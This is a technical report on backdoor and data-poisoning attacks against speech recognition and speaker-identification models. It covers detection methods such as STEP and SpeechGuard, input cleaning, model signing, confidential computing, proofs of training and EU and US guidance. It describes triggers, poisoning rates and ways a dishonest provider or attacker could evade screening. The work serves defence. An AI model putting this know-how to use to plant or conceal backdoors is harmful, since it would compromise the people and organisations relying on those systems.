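Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in *GDBack* (2026), an attack on speaker identification. The trigger is a filter that slightly delays frequencies around 4,000 Hz without making any frequency louder or quieter. The attacker's target speaker had an anomaly index of 1.71, and several untargeted speakers scored about as high or higher. Neural Cleanse searches for something to add to the input, so it is poorly suited to a trigger that transforms the whole recording. It should have the same problem with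 triggers that change the recording's speed or rhythm.

Other models have no suspicious label to find. A transcription model can output any sentence, so the defender can't run a search for each one. FAB, the siren attack on speech encoders, pushes the encoder's output towards a fixed list of numbers rather than a class. Yun and colleagues considered defences designed for image and text encoders but rejected them for this reason.

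Pruning can remove a backdoor even if the defender hasn't identified the trigger. It relies on the idea that some neurons respond to the trigger and do little else. The defender runs clean speech through the model, measures each neuron's average activity and removes the least active neurons first, stopping when accuracy on clean speech begins to fall. Some further training on clean speech can then restore the lost accuracy.

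In practice, pruning tends to weaken the backdoor and the model's ordinary performance together. In the *GDBack* experiments, light pruning hardly weakened the attack, and pruning heavy enough to suppress it made the model noticeably worse at recognising speakers. With *DRL-CLBA* (2026), a clean-label attack on speech classifiers, accuracy and attack success fell almost together at high pruning rates. The same thing happened when Yun and colleagues pruned their siren model.

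Perhaps these backdoors share neurons with normal speech processing. That would be unsurprising when the trigger is itself a property of speech.

### Screening inputs through the API

A customer who can't see the training data or the weights can still test each recording as it arrives, usually by sending the model several altered copies and seeing how its answers change.

*SpeechGuard*, which first appeared at a 2024 conference, adapts an image method called STRIP. It mixes the incoming recording *x* with other sounds *p*, one at a time, to get *x* + *αp*. The number *α* adjusts the volume so that the added sound has a tenth of the recording's power. A clean "go" mixed with other sounds should make the model less certain, while a strong trigger should keep the answer at "stop". SpeechGuard measures the uncertainty as entropy, averaged over the *N* mixed copies:

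*H* = (1/*N*) Σ (−Σ *y* log₂ *y*)

The inner sum runs over the probabilities *y* that the model gives to each label. With ten commands, *H* is 0 when the model always gives one label all the probability and 3.3 when it always gives all ten equal probability. A recording with unusually low entropy is suspect.

The researchers tested two small models on ten spoken commands and on spoken digits, with three added sounds as triggers. When they set the threshold to flag 1% of clean clips, SpeechGuard missed between 0% and 16.1% of the triggered ones. When they set it to flag 5%, SpeechGuard missed at most 10%. One of the triggers, which the paper calls ultrasonic, was a 6,000 Hz tone that most people could hear.

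SpeechGuard needs the probability of every label, which many commercial services don't provide.

#### How STEP scores a recording

A newer detector, *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's final answer. It combines two kinds of alteration because triggers can be unusually strong or unusually delicate. A strong trigger still controls the answer when other speech drowns out the words, while a delicate one fails after a little noise or echo, even though the words remain clear.

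To find strong triggers, STEP mixes the recording with randomly chosen clean speech:

*x̃* = *αx* + (1 − *α*)*x*(random)

It uses three values of *α* and five random clips for each value, and records the share of answers that differ from the original. For a clean "go", those shares might be 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 as the other speech gets louder. For a "go" with a strong click, they might be 0, 0 and 0.2, because the model keeps answering "stop".

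STEP looks for delicate triggers by making 11 copies of a recording, altered in ways that should preserve the meaning, such as added noise, room echo, echo removal, resampling, low-pass filtering and small changes of speed. It records only whether the model's answer changes for each copy. A clean "go" should nearly always remain "go", while the answer for a recording with a delicate trigger will often change from the attacker's choice to the correct one.

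The two tests produce two short lists for each recording, one of three numbers and one of 11 yes-or-no results. STEP trains a one-class support vector machine for each kind of list. This program learns a boundary around normal examples and scores new ones by how far they depart from it. Training requires only clean recordings, so the defender doesn't need an example of an attack.

The final score is a weighted average of the two:

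*s* = (1 − *β*)*s*(distortion) + *βs*(mixing)

*β* = (1/*σ*²(mixing)) / (1/*σ*²(distortion) + 1/*σ*²(mixing))

Each *σ*² is the variance of that score among clean recordings, so the test with the lower variance gets more weight. If the variances are 0.01 for mixing and 0.04 for distortion, *β* is 0.8. The defender then chooses a threshold that flags an acceptable share of clean recordings.

Screening one recording takes 26 queries beyond the original request, 15 for mixing and 11 for distortion. Whoever runs the model can process the copies together, so the delay may be short. A customer who pays by the second of audio would pay about 27 times as much.

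#### What STEP detected

Wang and colleagues tested STEP on seven attacks against a speaker-identification model with 251 speakers. They report AUROC and the equal error rate. AUROC is the probability that STEP scores a random triggered recording as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The equal error rate is the value at which STEP's miss rate and false-alarm rate are the same.

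| Trigger | STRIP, AUROC | STEP, AUROC | STEP, equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0.51% |
| Raised pitch with a masked sound | 91.61% | 97.34% | 8.47% |
| Emotional voice | 76.56% | 97.65% | 6.78% |
| Stylistic audio effect | 88.42% | 94.96% | 8.13% |
| Environmental sound | 100.00% | 99.85% | 0.31% |
| Echo of a particular room | 76.23% | 95.67% | 7.53% |
| High-frequency tone | 99.97% | 100.00% | 0.06% |
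| Average | 90.39% | 97.92% | 4.54% |

STRIP does as well as STEP on simple added sounds, the only kind of trigger SpeechGuard tested. STEP does better on triggers that change the voice or the whole recording. The mixing test alone had an AUROC of 57% for emotional voices and 58% for room echo, while the distortion test alone reached 94% for both.

Three other image methods did much worse, in one case for a reason specific to audio. SCALE-UP checks whether a model's answer stays the same when the input is amplified. Many speech models first adjust every recording to a standard volume, which cancels the change, so SCALE-UP did no better than guessing. It scored above 98% on a different speaker model without that adjustment.

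STEP worked about as well on a second speaker-identification model and on a command recogniser of the same design as the original model. On two command recognisers of other designs, the equal error rate rose to 10.6% and 11.7%. The rate was 1.2% on speaker verification, but that test used only a simple tone. Wang and colleagues also played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them on three phones. STEP detected every recording that still activated the backdoor.

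The attacks in these tests may have been easier to detect than a careful attacker's. Wang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data, whereas many of the attacks described earlier needed 1% or less, and a weaker backdoor might be harder to detect. None of the attackers knew about STEP. Wang and colleagues argue that evading both tests would be difficult, because a trigger that survives noise and echo tends to dominate when mixed with other speech. That is plausible, but they leave testing it to future work. They also didn't test a backdoor that responds to one person's natural voice, and noise or echo does little to hide who is speaking.

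A dishonest provider could also evade detection, because it would see 27 similar recordings arrive together and could answer the copies in whatever way looks normal.

### One triggered request in 100,000

An equal error rate of 4.54% sounds good until a service has to use it on real traffic, where attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 contains a trigger, and the detector misses 4.54% of triggered requests and wrongly flags 4.54% of clean ones. A million requests would then produce:

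- 10 triggered requests, of which the detector catches about 9.5
- 999,990 clean requests, of which it flags about 45,400

Only about one alarm in 4,800 is real. Listening to ten seconds of audio for each alarm would take 126 hours, and the listener might not hear anything odd in the nine or ten real ones.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 300,000 clean recordings without one false alarm. STEP's best result, 0.06% for the high-frequency tone, would still give about 600 false alarms per million requests.

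The calculation also slightly overstates the detector's performance. Finding the threshold at which both error rates are equal requires triggered recordings, which a real defender doesn't have. The 4.54% is an average over seven attacks, each with its own threshold, but a service has to choose one threshold without knowing which attack to expect.

Screening becomes more practical when the service checks only requests that could do serious harm. If one request in 1,000 is for a payment, a million requests include 1,000 payments, and the detector wrongly flags about 45 of them. The service can ask those customers to confirm on a screen. The detector still catches most attacks if the attacker is after payments.

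The rarity of attacks also affects the second half of SpeechGuard, which tries to repair suspicious recordings. It trains a network to produce a mask that keeps the parts of a spectrogram where speech is stronger than the trigger and deletes the rest. This cut the attack success rate from at least 98% to below 10%, and the model then gave the right answer for 61% to 95% of the repaired recordings. But the researchers trained the network on 100 triggered recordings, along with clean ones. At one attack per 100,000 requests, a service would have to handle ten million requests to collect that many, and find them among hundreds of thousands of false alarms.

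Checking training data is easier in this respect. In the set of 20,000 clips, 1% were poisoned, a thousand times the share in this example, so a third of the clips flagged by the label check were actually poisoned.

### Why the theorem on untestable models leaves screening open

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no feasible number of queries can establish that a model has no backdoor. Their result doesn't rule out screening inputs, because an attacker has to send a triggered recording to use the backdoor. The screener therefore doesn't have to search for one among all possible recordings, as a tester does.

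To use a digital-signature backdoor, an attacker sends a recording with a valid signature hidden in its last binary digits. A screener can test for this by changing one of those digits and running the model again. The change makes the signature invalid, so the answer switches from "accept" to "reject". A model without a backdoor would rarely give different answers to two recordings that sound identical.

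This doesn't prove that screening works either. The attacker could design the signature to tolerate small changes, forcing the screener to use larger ones, which also change an honest model's answers and cause false alarms. The theorem doesn't establish which side wins, so the question has to be settled by experiments like Wang and colleagues'.

### Cleaning every input

A defender can avoid false alarms by trying to remove any trigger from every recording before the model processes it, but this alters every user's audio.

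*Hidden in Plain Sound* (Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, 2024) shows that poisoned fine-tuning data can make a small pretrained transcription model output a whole phrase chosen by an attacker. The researchers fine-tuned Whisper Tiny, the smallest Whisper model, on recordings of seven people speaking 100 commands for a robotic vehicle. In some recordings, they placed a sound such as a finger snap or a car horn before or after the speech and added a phrase such as "shut down" to the transcript. With 5% of the recordings poisoned, the model produced the attacker's phrase about 90% of the time when the sound came with speech.

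Their defence uses voice activity detection, which estimates whether each piece of a recording contains speech. The program cuts the recording into pieces of 32 or 64 milliseconds, discards those that seem unlikely to be speech and joins the rest. The researchers turned the volume down first, because they found this made other sounds easier to tell from speech, and restored it afterwards.

The defence almost eliminated the finger snap and the sound of a hydraulic lift. A car horn after the speech was much harder to remove, and in the worst case the attack's success rate fell only from about 90% to 60%. Bartolini and colleagues suggest that the detector was still influenced by the speech it had just processed. With the settings they recommend, the word error rate on ordinary commands rose from 1% to 4%, and with the worst settings it reached 9.5%. Transcription still ran faster than real time.

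A defense that removes everything except speech can't remove a trigger that is part of the speech. Lin and colleagues showed this for speaking speed in their experiments on refusals, and it also applies to Krčo and colleagues' backdoor, which responds to a person's voice. Very short triggers such as PaddingBack's can also get through, although Bartolini and colleagues suspect that PaddingBack's designers tried voice activity detection only with its default settings.

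Resampling and low-pass filtering remove high frequencies, so they should work against high-pitched triggers. Wang and colleagues note that such simple processing can neutralise TrojanModel, the attack that changes a transcription model directly. Other triggers survive this processing. The *GDBack* experiments applied both treatments to three speaker-identification models.

| Treatment | Accuracy on clean speech, three models | Attack success, three models |
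|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9%, 99.6%, 99.3% | 99.7%, 98.7%, 94.9% |
| Resample to 8,000 samples per second | 10.3%, 10.0%, 55.6% | 91.8%, 78.4%, 96.7% |
| Remove everything above 3,400 Hz | 13.6%, 13.4%, 94.1% | 98.9%, 96.8%, 98.2% |

The low-pass filter made the first two models almost useless. Their high attack success rates don't prove that the trigger survived, because models this inaccurate might assign filtered recordings to the target speaker even without a trigger. The third model is more informative because it still recognised 94.1% of clean recordings after filtering, and the attack worked 98.2% of the time.

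Noise reduction has a similar limit, since it is meant to keep the speech and remove everything else. SpeechGuard's mask is a form of noise reduction trained for one trigger, and it worked best when the trigger occupied a narrow band of frequencies. Random noise overlaps the speech, and removing it cut the model's accuracy on clean clips by 14 to 36 percentage points.

*BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also cleans inputs without querying the model, but it was designed for image classification, and its tests don't show whether it works on audio. One stage finds a patch that has replaced part of a picture and paints over it. Most added sounds overlap the speech instead of replacing it, so there is no patch to find.

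### Which methods researchers have tried on transcription

Most of the encouraging results come from models that choose from a fixed list of commands or speakers. The table shows the tasks in these experiments.

| Method | What the defender needs | Classification or verification | Transcription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering without labels | Training data | Commands | Not tested |
| Spectral signatures | Training data | Commands | Not tested |
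| Activation clustering | Training data and a model trained on it | Commands, emotion, gender, age | Failed with two clusters, worked with four |
| Trigger reconstruction | Weights | Speaker identification | Not tested |
| Pruning | Weights | Speaker identification and other speech classification | Weakened the siren attack but doubled ordinary errors |
| SpeechGuard | Label probabilities | Commands and digits | Not tested |
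| STEP | Final answers | Speaker identification, commands, speaker verification | Not tested |
| Voice activity detection | The recording | Speaker identification | Stopped some sounds, at some cost in accuracy |

Wang and colleagues suggest extending STEP to transcription by measuring how much the transcript changes, for example with a character error rate, instead of checking whether a label changes. This could work when the backdoor replaces a whole sentence, because breaking the trigger would change nearly every word. A payload that only adds or removes a "not" would be much harder to detect, because breaking its trigger changes one word in the transcript, and so does ordinary background noise.

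## What cloud providers can guarantee

A cloud provider can limit who is able to tamper with a speech model, and it can give customers evidence about where the model came from and which program processed their audio. Neither the provider nor any test described so far can show that the model is free of backdoors.

### How model signing works

A digital signature lets a customer check that a model came from a particular publisher and has not changed since. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. One signature covers all the files that make up a model, including the weights, the settings and any datasets published with them. For a speech recogniser, the process could go like this:

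1. The publisher's signing program computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash.
2. The program writes the location and hash of every file into a list called a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
3. The program signs the manifest with a private key and saves the signature in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.
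4. The publisher links the key to an identity. A company can use its own certificates. Smaller publishers can use Sigstore, a free service that issues a short-lived certificate once they have logged in to an account such as Google or GitHub.
5. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
6. The customer's program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature and the signer's identity.

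If an attacker replaces the weights, they no longer match the manifest. If the attacker edits the manifest too, its signature becomes invalid. The attacker could sign the new manifest, but the signature would not be the original signer's. Customers can detect this only if they decide in advance whose signature to accept, so the verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires them to specify both the signer's expected identity and the company that vouches for it.

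The software for signing model files is free, and most of the work is reading each file once. At two bytes per weight, the largest Whisper model takes up about 3 GB, which an ordinary computer can hash in well under a minute.

HiddenLayer, which helped write the specification, says the hubs NVIDIA NGC and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. A provider could also check signatures when it loads a customer's model. That would have stopped the attack on Vertex AI in which an outsider replaced a file during the upload, if the customer had signed the model beforehand.

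### What a signature leaves open

A signature establishes origin and integrity, and Maruseac and colleagues claim no more than that. A publisher that has trained an encoder to fail when a siren sounds can still sign it, and every check will pass. Signing protects a dataset only from changes made after it is signed, so Red Hat's claim that signing helps prevent dataset poisoning does not hold for a dataset that already contained 200 poisoned clips.

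The takeover of Kokoro's Hugging Face account shows why it matters where a publisher keeps its signing key. If Hexgrad had signed Kokoro with a key stored on a home computer, the researchers who bought the expired domain and reset the password would have controlled the account but not the key. Customers who checked signatures would then have rejected a replacement model. The package *model-signing 1.1.1* also supports keys held in separate hardware devices, which are harder to steal.

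Signing through Sigstore might have failed in this case. If Hexgrad's signing identity had been an email address at hexgrad.com, the domain's new owner could have received its mail and perhaps taken over the login tied to it. The replacement would then have had a valid signature under the expected identity. The public log would have contained an entry that Hexgrad never made, but only someone watching the log would have noticed.

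Customers also have to reject models without a signature. Otherwise an attacker can simply delete it.

### Records of how a model was made

A customer who wants to know how a publisher made a model needs more than a signature. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the developer ralphbean distinguishes signatures from provenance records, which describe how a model was built, and bills of materials, which list what went into it, such as training datasets, pretrained models and software libraries. Publishers can sign both kinds of record and attach them to the model.

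For a recogniser adapted from Whisper, the provenance record might identify the training program, the starting checkpoint and the dataset by their hashes, along with the hash of the resulting weights. If the customer later learned that a contractor had poisoned that dataset, they could find every model trained on it. The bill of materials would let them trace models by the libraries they use in the same way. When NVIDIA announced a flaw in NeMo, a company with good records could have listed the affected models in minutes.

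These records are easy to produce when software writes them automatically during training, but much harder to reconstruct afterwards. They also depend on the honesty of whoever produces them. A dishonest training service can record the correct program and dataset, then deliver weights from a different run. Even an accurate record may cover only the latest stage of training. Dang and Ngo could document their fine-tuning data completely, but only Alibaba could provide the record for the model they started from.

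In 2025 the signing format did not yet have a standard place for most of this information. Maruseac and colleagues said OpenSSF was working with another industry group to add training data sources, model versions and the hardware used.

### Machines that the provider's staff cannot read

Confidential computing is meant to limit what the people who run the machines can see or change. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory and separate from all other software. Microsoft's version combines AMD processors with NVIDIA's H100 GPUs and also protects data travelling between the two chips. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing*, even Microsoft's administrators cannot read or alter what is inside the environment.

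Customers can check this through attestation, which provides cryptographic evidence of what software a remote machine is running. When one of these machines starts, a security processor inside the AMD chip hashes the first software to load. The machine then records hashes of the later parts, including the operating system kernel and the contents of the main disk. The security processor signs its report with a key specific to that chip and its firmware. The GPU signs its own report with a key that traces back to one NVIDIA installed at the factory.

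A customer's software encrypts a recording before sending it, and only the matching private key can decrypt it. To get that key, the machine sends its reports to Microsoft's attestation service, which checks them and issues a token. A key service compares the token with a published policy listing the software it will accept. If they match, it releases the private key in a form that only that machine can unlock. A machine running an altered transcription program would have different hashes, so it could not get the key to decrypt the audio.

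Microsoft still has to update its software, sometimes urgently. It can change the program at any time, but must first record the new version in a public ledger that it cannot rewrite. It serves all customers the same recorded versions, so it could not secretly give one bank a tampered transcriber, though it could give everyone a tampered one until an auditor noticed. Auditors can't always read the source code, because some OpenAI models use proprietary programs. For those, Microsoft may have to rely on limits to what the program can write or send.

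This protects well against a rogue administrator, another customer on the same hardware, or a thief who has stolen a Microsoft employee's password, but not against a backdoor already in the weights when the machine loaded them. The customer also has to trust AMD and NVIDIA, and their chips have to resist physical tampering because the provider has physical access to them.

#### Confidential Whisper is still a preview

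In September 2024, Microsoft announced a preview of its first confidential AI service, which runs the speech recognition model Whisper entirely inside protected machines. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing Preview*, the attestation covers all the software on the machine, including the container with Whisper, and Microsoft signs a bill of materials for it. The customer has to run a small program that encrypts recordings and decrypts transcripts. Transcription takes longer than with ordinary Whisper, though Microsoft doesn't say how much longer.

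Two years later, *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026), slides by the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud, still listed the service as a preview. Companies are usually reluctant to run a payment system on a preview. Microsoft's product list, *Azure offerings*, includes confidential Whisper but no confidential version of custom speech, the company's adaptation service.

The service doesn't store recordings or transcripts, which is good for privacy but makes an attack harder to investigate. If a bank suspected that someone had used a trigger last month, Microsoft would have no audio to search, so the bank would need its own copies.

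#### Training on a confidential machine

Customers can already rent the machines directly and run their own training code on them. Microsoft made them generally available in September 2024. *General Availability* (Hande, 2024) recommends them for training or fine-tuning small and medium-sized models such as Whisper. It reports that the protection slows most models negligibly during prediction. Small models slow down more, because encrypting traffic between the processor and the GPU takes a larger share of their running time. Processing more recordings at once reduces the effect. The tests used language models and didn't measure training, so they give only a rough idea of the slowdown for speech models.

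The size of the machine is a tighter limit. Microsoft says it has one GPU with 94 GB of memory. That should be enough for a job like Dang and Ngo's. But MERaLiON was trained on 128 GPUs, and repeating that training on one would take 256 days, even if the model fitted in memory and the GPU was as fast as each of those 128.

A managed service would be easier to use because Microsoft would write and maintain the training program. In 2024, Microsoft listed confidential fine-tuning and pretraining only as future plans, and Russinovich's 2026 list of services includes neither.

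### Faithful training on poisoned data

Suppose a company fine-tunes a command recogniser on a confidential machine, and a contractor has poisoned 200 of the 20,000 training clips. The machine attests that it ran the right program, but that program learns the backdoor along with the commands. Adding a hash of the dataset to the attestation would prove that the machine used those 20,000 clips, but would not reveal that 200 of them were poisoned.

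Confidential training can still rule out several attacks that need control of the training program. An employee could not change the loss function, alter labels in memory or edit the finished weights without changing the attested software or breaking the hardware. Confidential training could also help against the theoretical attack by Goldwasser and colleagues, in which a dishonest trainer chooses the random numbers. If an auditor has read the attested program and it draws those numbers inside the protected machine, the trainer cannot choose them.

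An auditor has to read the code to catch an attack like Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's, which puts a hidden loss in a library. If the customer installs the tampered library, the machine will attest to it along with everything else, because the hash only identifies which version ran.

Secrecy can make poisoning harder to find. Microsoft promotes confidential computing as a way for organisations to train a model together without showing one another their data. Three banks could use it to build a fraud detector for phone calls. Each bank could check that the others ran the agreed program but could not listen to their recordings, so a poisoned set from one bank would reach the shared model without the other banks having heard it. To look for poisoned data, the banks could agree to run a label check inside the protected machine before training.

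Controls on network traffic have a similar gap. Russinovich describes a "virtual data diode" that restricts where a protected machine can send data, even if an attacker has compromised the service. This would stop a malicious program from uploading a hospital's recordings, but not the method of Song and colleagues, which hides the recordings in the model's weights, because the machine is supposed to send out the weights.

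### Proving that the training happened

A trainer could also prove what it did without special hardware. Jia and colleagues suggested one way in 2021, in *Proof-of-Learning*. The trainer saves checkpoints during training, along with the order of the data and the settings. A verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training for those intervals and compares the results. The check passes if

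distance(*W*(repeated), *W*(recorded)) ≤ *δ*

where each *W* is a set of weights and *δ* is a small tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because GPUs give slightly different results each time.

A fine-tuning run of 25,000 updates with a checkpoint every 100 produces 250 checkpoints, or about 750 GB for the largest Whisper model. If the verifier repeats ten of the 250 intervals, it redoes 4% of the training. That much computation is practical, but the check could easily miss a small manipulation. If the trainer cheated in ten intervals, ten random checks would miss all of them 66% of the time. Jia and colleagues proposed checking the largest changes in the weights instead, but this gives a dishonest trainer a reason to keep each change small.

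Proof-of-learning was meant to prove who had trained a model, so that a thief could not claim it, but it has proved vulnerable to forgery. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang and colleagues, including several of the method's original designers, forged its training records with a fraction of the computation that earlier forgeries required. They concluded that nobody could design a provably secure version without a better understanding of how deep networks learn. Part of the difficulty is that the tolerance allows changes that honest training would not have made.

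A zero-knowledge proof of training gives a much stronger guarantee. The trainer first publishes commitments, which fix the dataset and the model without revealing them. It then proves that the weights result from running the agreed training procedure on that dataset. A customer can check the proof without seeing the data, repeating the training or trusting a chip maker.

Producing such a proof takes the trainer a lot of computing time. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) describes a system called Kaizen, which needed about 15 minutes to prove one update on a batch of 16 examples for an image model with 10 million weights. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, however many updates it covered. At 15 minutes per update, proving 25,000 updates would take about 260 days, and the largest Whisper model has about 150 times as many weights.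 The methods of 2024 might be fast enough for a small command recogniser, but they were far too slow for a large transcription model.

Neither kind of proof does any better than attestation against poisoned data, and both would have to cover the random numbers too.

### Ordinary controls and contract terms

Most customers of a speech service get none of this evidence. They rely on the provider to isolate customers from one another, restrict which employees can reach models and recordings, log who changed what, and vet the models in its catalogue. These controls come with the service at little or no extra cost and address realistic attacks, such as those that exploit a stolen password or a carelessly granted permission.

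Logs depend on the provider to notice its own mistakes. Outside researchers found the isolation failures at Google and Cloudflare. A thief who logs in as the customer also leaves records that look like normal work. Logs are most useful for limiting the damage afterwards. If a company knows that someone took over an account on 3 March, it can restore the model and the recordings from 2 March, provided the intruder could not edit the log. Azure sells a ledger for this purpose with entries that nobody can change or erase.

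Cloud providers vet their model catalogues mostly by looking for malicious code and checking who the publisher is. Google, for example, searches daily for publishers who have disappeared. A "verified" label therefore does not necessarily mean that anyone has tested a speech model for backdoors.

The terms on customers' audio look like a privacy question, but they also determine whether a poisoned call to one customer could reach the model that everyone uses. The three largest providers start from different positions:

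- AWS's service terms, as they stood in 2025, let the company store audio sent to Amazon Transcribe and use it to improve its AI services unless the customer opts out.
- Google's documentation for Speech-to-Text in the same period gave the opposite default. Google did not log audio or transcripts unless the customer opted in.
- Microsoft promised in its 2024 description of confidential inferencing that it never shares Azure AI customers' data with other customers or uses it to train its foundation models.

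Opting out at AWS keeps a customer's own recordings out of the shared model, but other customers' recordings can still reach it. Customers can't check any of these promises from outside. Confidential Whisper comes closest to allowing this, because auditors can inspect what the attested software does with the audio.

All three companies also publish a "shared responsibility" model. The provider looks after the buildings, machines and underlying software, and the customer looks after accounts, permissions and data. The division depends on the service, so customers who train their own models are responsible for more than those who only call an API. Under this division, the customer is responsible for poisoned recordings in their storage folder, even when the provider's training service produces a backdoored model from them.

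The table compares the protections for a company that uses speech models.

| Protection | What it checks | Who it can stop | What gets past it | Cost | Available for speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model signature | Files match what the named signer released | Someone who replaces files without the signing key | A backdoor planted before signing | Very low | Yes, if the publisher signs |
| Provenance record and bill of materials | What the maker says went into the model | Mostly helps to trace a known problem | A false record, or unknown poison in a listed dataset | Low if automatic | Yes, but depends on the publisher |
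| Confidential predictions | Which software handles the audio | Provider's staff, other customers | A backdoor in the weights | Slower transcription, extra setup | Preview, for Whisper |
| Confidential training | Which program did the training | Provider's staff, other customers | Poisoned data, malicious code in an approved program | Uncertain; one GPU per machine | Yes, with the customer's own code |
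| Proof of learning | Whether selected steps can be repeated | A careless cheat | Forged records, poisoned data | Storage and some repeated training | Research only |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Whether the weights follow from the data | A dishonest trainer | Poisoned data | Minutes per update in 2024 | Research only |
| Access limits, isolation and logs | Who may change what | Outsiders, most employees | Stolen accounts, faults in the controls | Usually included | Yes |

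### What government guidance recommends

Two official documents from 2025 deal directly with poisoning, but neither binds companies in general. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues defines the attacks and discusses defences but sets no standard that a provider could be certified against.

The other document, *AI Data Security* (2025), gives more practical advice. The US National Security Agency published it with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise organisations to keep a signed history of their data, in which people can add entries but not edit old ones. Whoever changes a dataset should sign the change. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the organisation should cancel the run and look for what has changed. The agencies also recommend secure enclaves, another name for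 protected execution environments.

This would make it much harder for someone to edit a speech team's stored recordings without being noticed, but it would not expose a contractor who signed and delivered clips that were already poisoned.

The agencies also suggest asking suppliers of datasets and models for a formal certificate that their systems are free of known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier who has never looked for poisoned recordings could sign it honestly. It may still be worth having, because it gives the customer something to enforce if the supplier did know.

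The agencies' warning about data from the web resembles the Kokoro case. Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, and anyone can buy the domains that have expired and put different files there. The agencies say that roughly $1,000 is often enough to poison such a dataset effectively, and that $60 was enough in one case. They recommend that whoever compiles a list publish a hash for each file, so that anyone who downloads the files later can discard those that have changed. Their examples are image collections, but a list of links to online speech recordings would have the same weakness.

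When nobody has compiled or checked the data, the agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites. This could work for a famous picture and its caption, but it rarely would for speech, because most recordings and their transcripts appear in one place. The agencies also advise organisations that can't check web data properly to avoid it for now.

Some of the agencies' advice is poorly suited to backdoors. They suggest watching for abrupt changes in a model's performance to tell an attack from ordinary drift, in which real-world inputs change gradually, but a well-made backdoor causes no abrupt change. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples if there are only a few, but in many of the successful attacks on command recognisers, clean clips already outnumbered poisoned ones by about 100 to one.

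The NSA and its partners call the filtering of malicious training data "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods. Ideally, they say, the makers of large models would publish evidence that their filters work, and customers would review that evidence before accepting a model.

### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act goes further by making protection against poisoning a legal duty for some systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they behave. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. Altering a pretrained speech encoder would be an example of such tampering.

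The article doesn't name specific measures, so a maker could argue for signatures, data checks, confidential training or something else. Its general cybersecurity rule concerns unauthorised third parties, and a cloud provider that deliberately planted a backdoor would be hard to describe as one. The more specific rule on poisoning doesn't use that wording.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

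Many speech products will never be covered. Annex III includes emotion recognition and remote biometric identification, so software that judges callers' moods or picks out a wanted person's voice would normally count as high-risk. But the Act excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as an ordinary voice login. Plain transcription is not on the list either, though it could be part of a system that is, such as one that scores recorded job interviews.

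The duty falls mainly on the company that puts the high-risk system on the market. A firm that builds an emotion recogniser from a downloaded encoder and trains it on rented machines is therefore responsible for the result. Under Article 25(4), suppliers of components and services must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access that the firm needs to comply, and the 2026 regulation made it possible to fine breaches of this duty. A cloud company that sells a training service for such a system would have to sign such an agreement, but someone who publishes a free, open-source speech encoder generally would not.

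## What customers can do

Suppose a bank wants to let callers make payments by talking to a voice agent. A cloud speech recogniser, which the bank has adapted with 500 hours of its own calls, transcribes the calls. A language model reads the transcript and starts the payment, and a speech synthesiser from a model hub reads out the reply. The bank can't prove that any of these models is free of backdoors, but it can make a backdoor less likely and arrange its payments so that a wrong transcript alone doesn't move money.

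### Choosing and adapting a model

Before comparing prices, the bank's speech team should decide what it needs to inspect. If it wants to examine the model's weights, it needs managed training or its own machines. An adaptation service is enough if the team only wants to control its own data and stay on one model version.

The team should also check whether it needs to adapt the model at all, because adaptation gives everyone who handles those 500 hours some influence over the result. According to Microsoft's *Choose a model for Custom Speech*, customers can deploy a base model without training it and keep that version fixed. The team could first try a base model on its test calls. It would still pay for use and hosting, but it would avoid the fee Microsoft charges for training base models created since October 2023.

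If the adapted model is clearly better, the team should record who made and transcribed each recording, when it arrived and the file's hash. Software can do this easily on arrival. Contractors should return only text, which the bank pairs with its original audio. A dishonest contractor could still write false transcripts but couldn't add a click to the audio, so the trigger would have to be something already in the calls, such as one customer's voice.

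Splitting transcription among many contractors helps less than one might expect. If ten contractors each transcribe 50 hours, one of them could poison 5% of the data by falsifying half of its transcripts. At that poisoning rate, Bartolini and colleagues made a small Whisper model output a chosen phrase, although they also altered the audio. Before training, the team should therefore compare all the transcripts with another recogniser's output and listen to the calls where the two differ.

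### Fixing the version

The bank never receives the weights of a rented model, so it can't compute their hash. It can record the model's identifier and keep its endpoint on that model until the model expires. Microsoft counts the two years from the end of the quarter in which the model is created, and its quarters end on the 15th of January, April, July and October. A custom model created on 1 March 2027 would expire on 15 April 2029. The live endpoint would then switch to the newest base model without an error, so the operations team needs to test a replacement well before that date.

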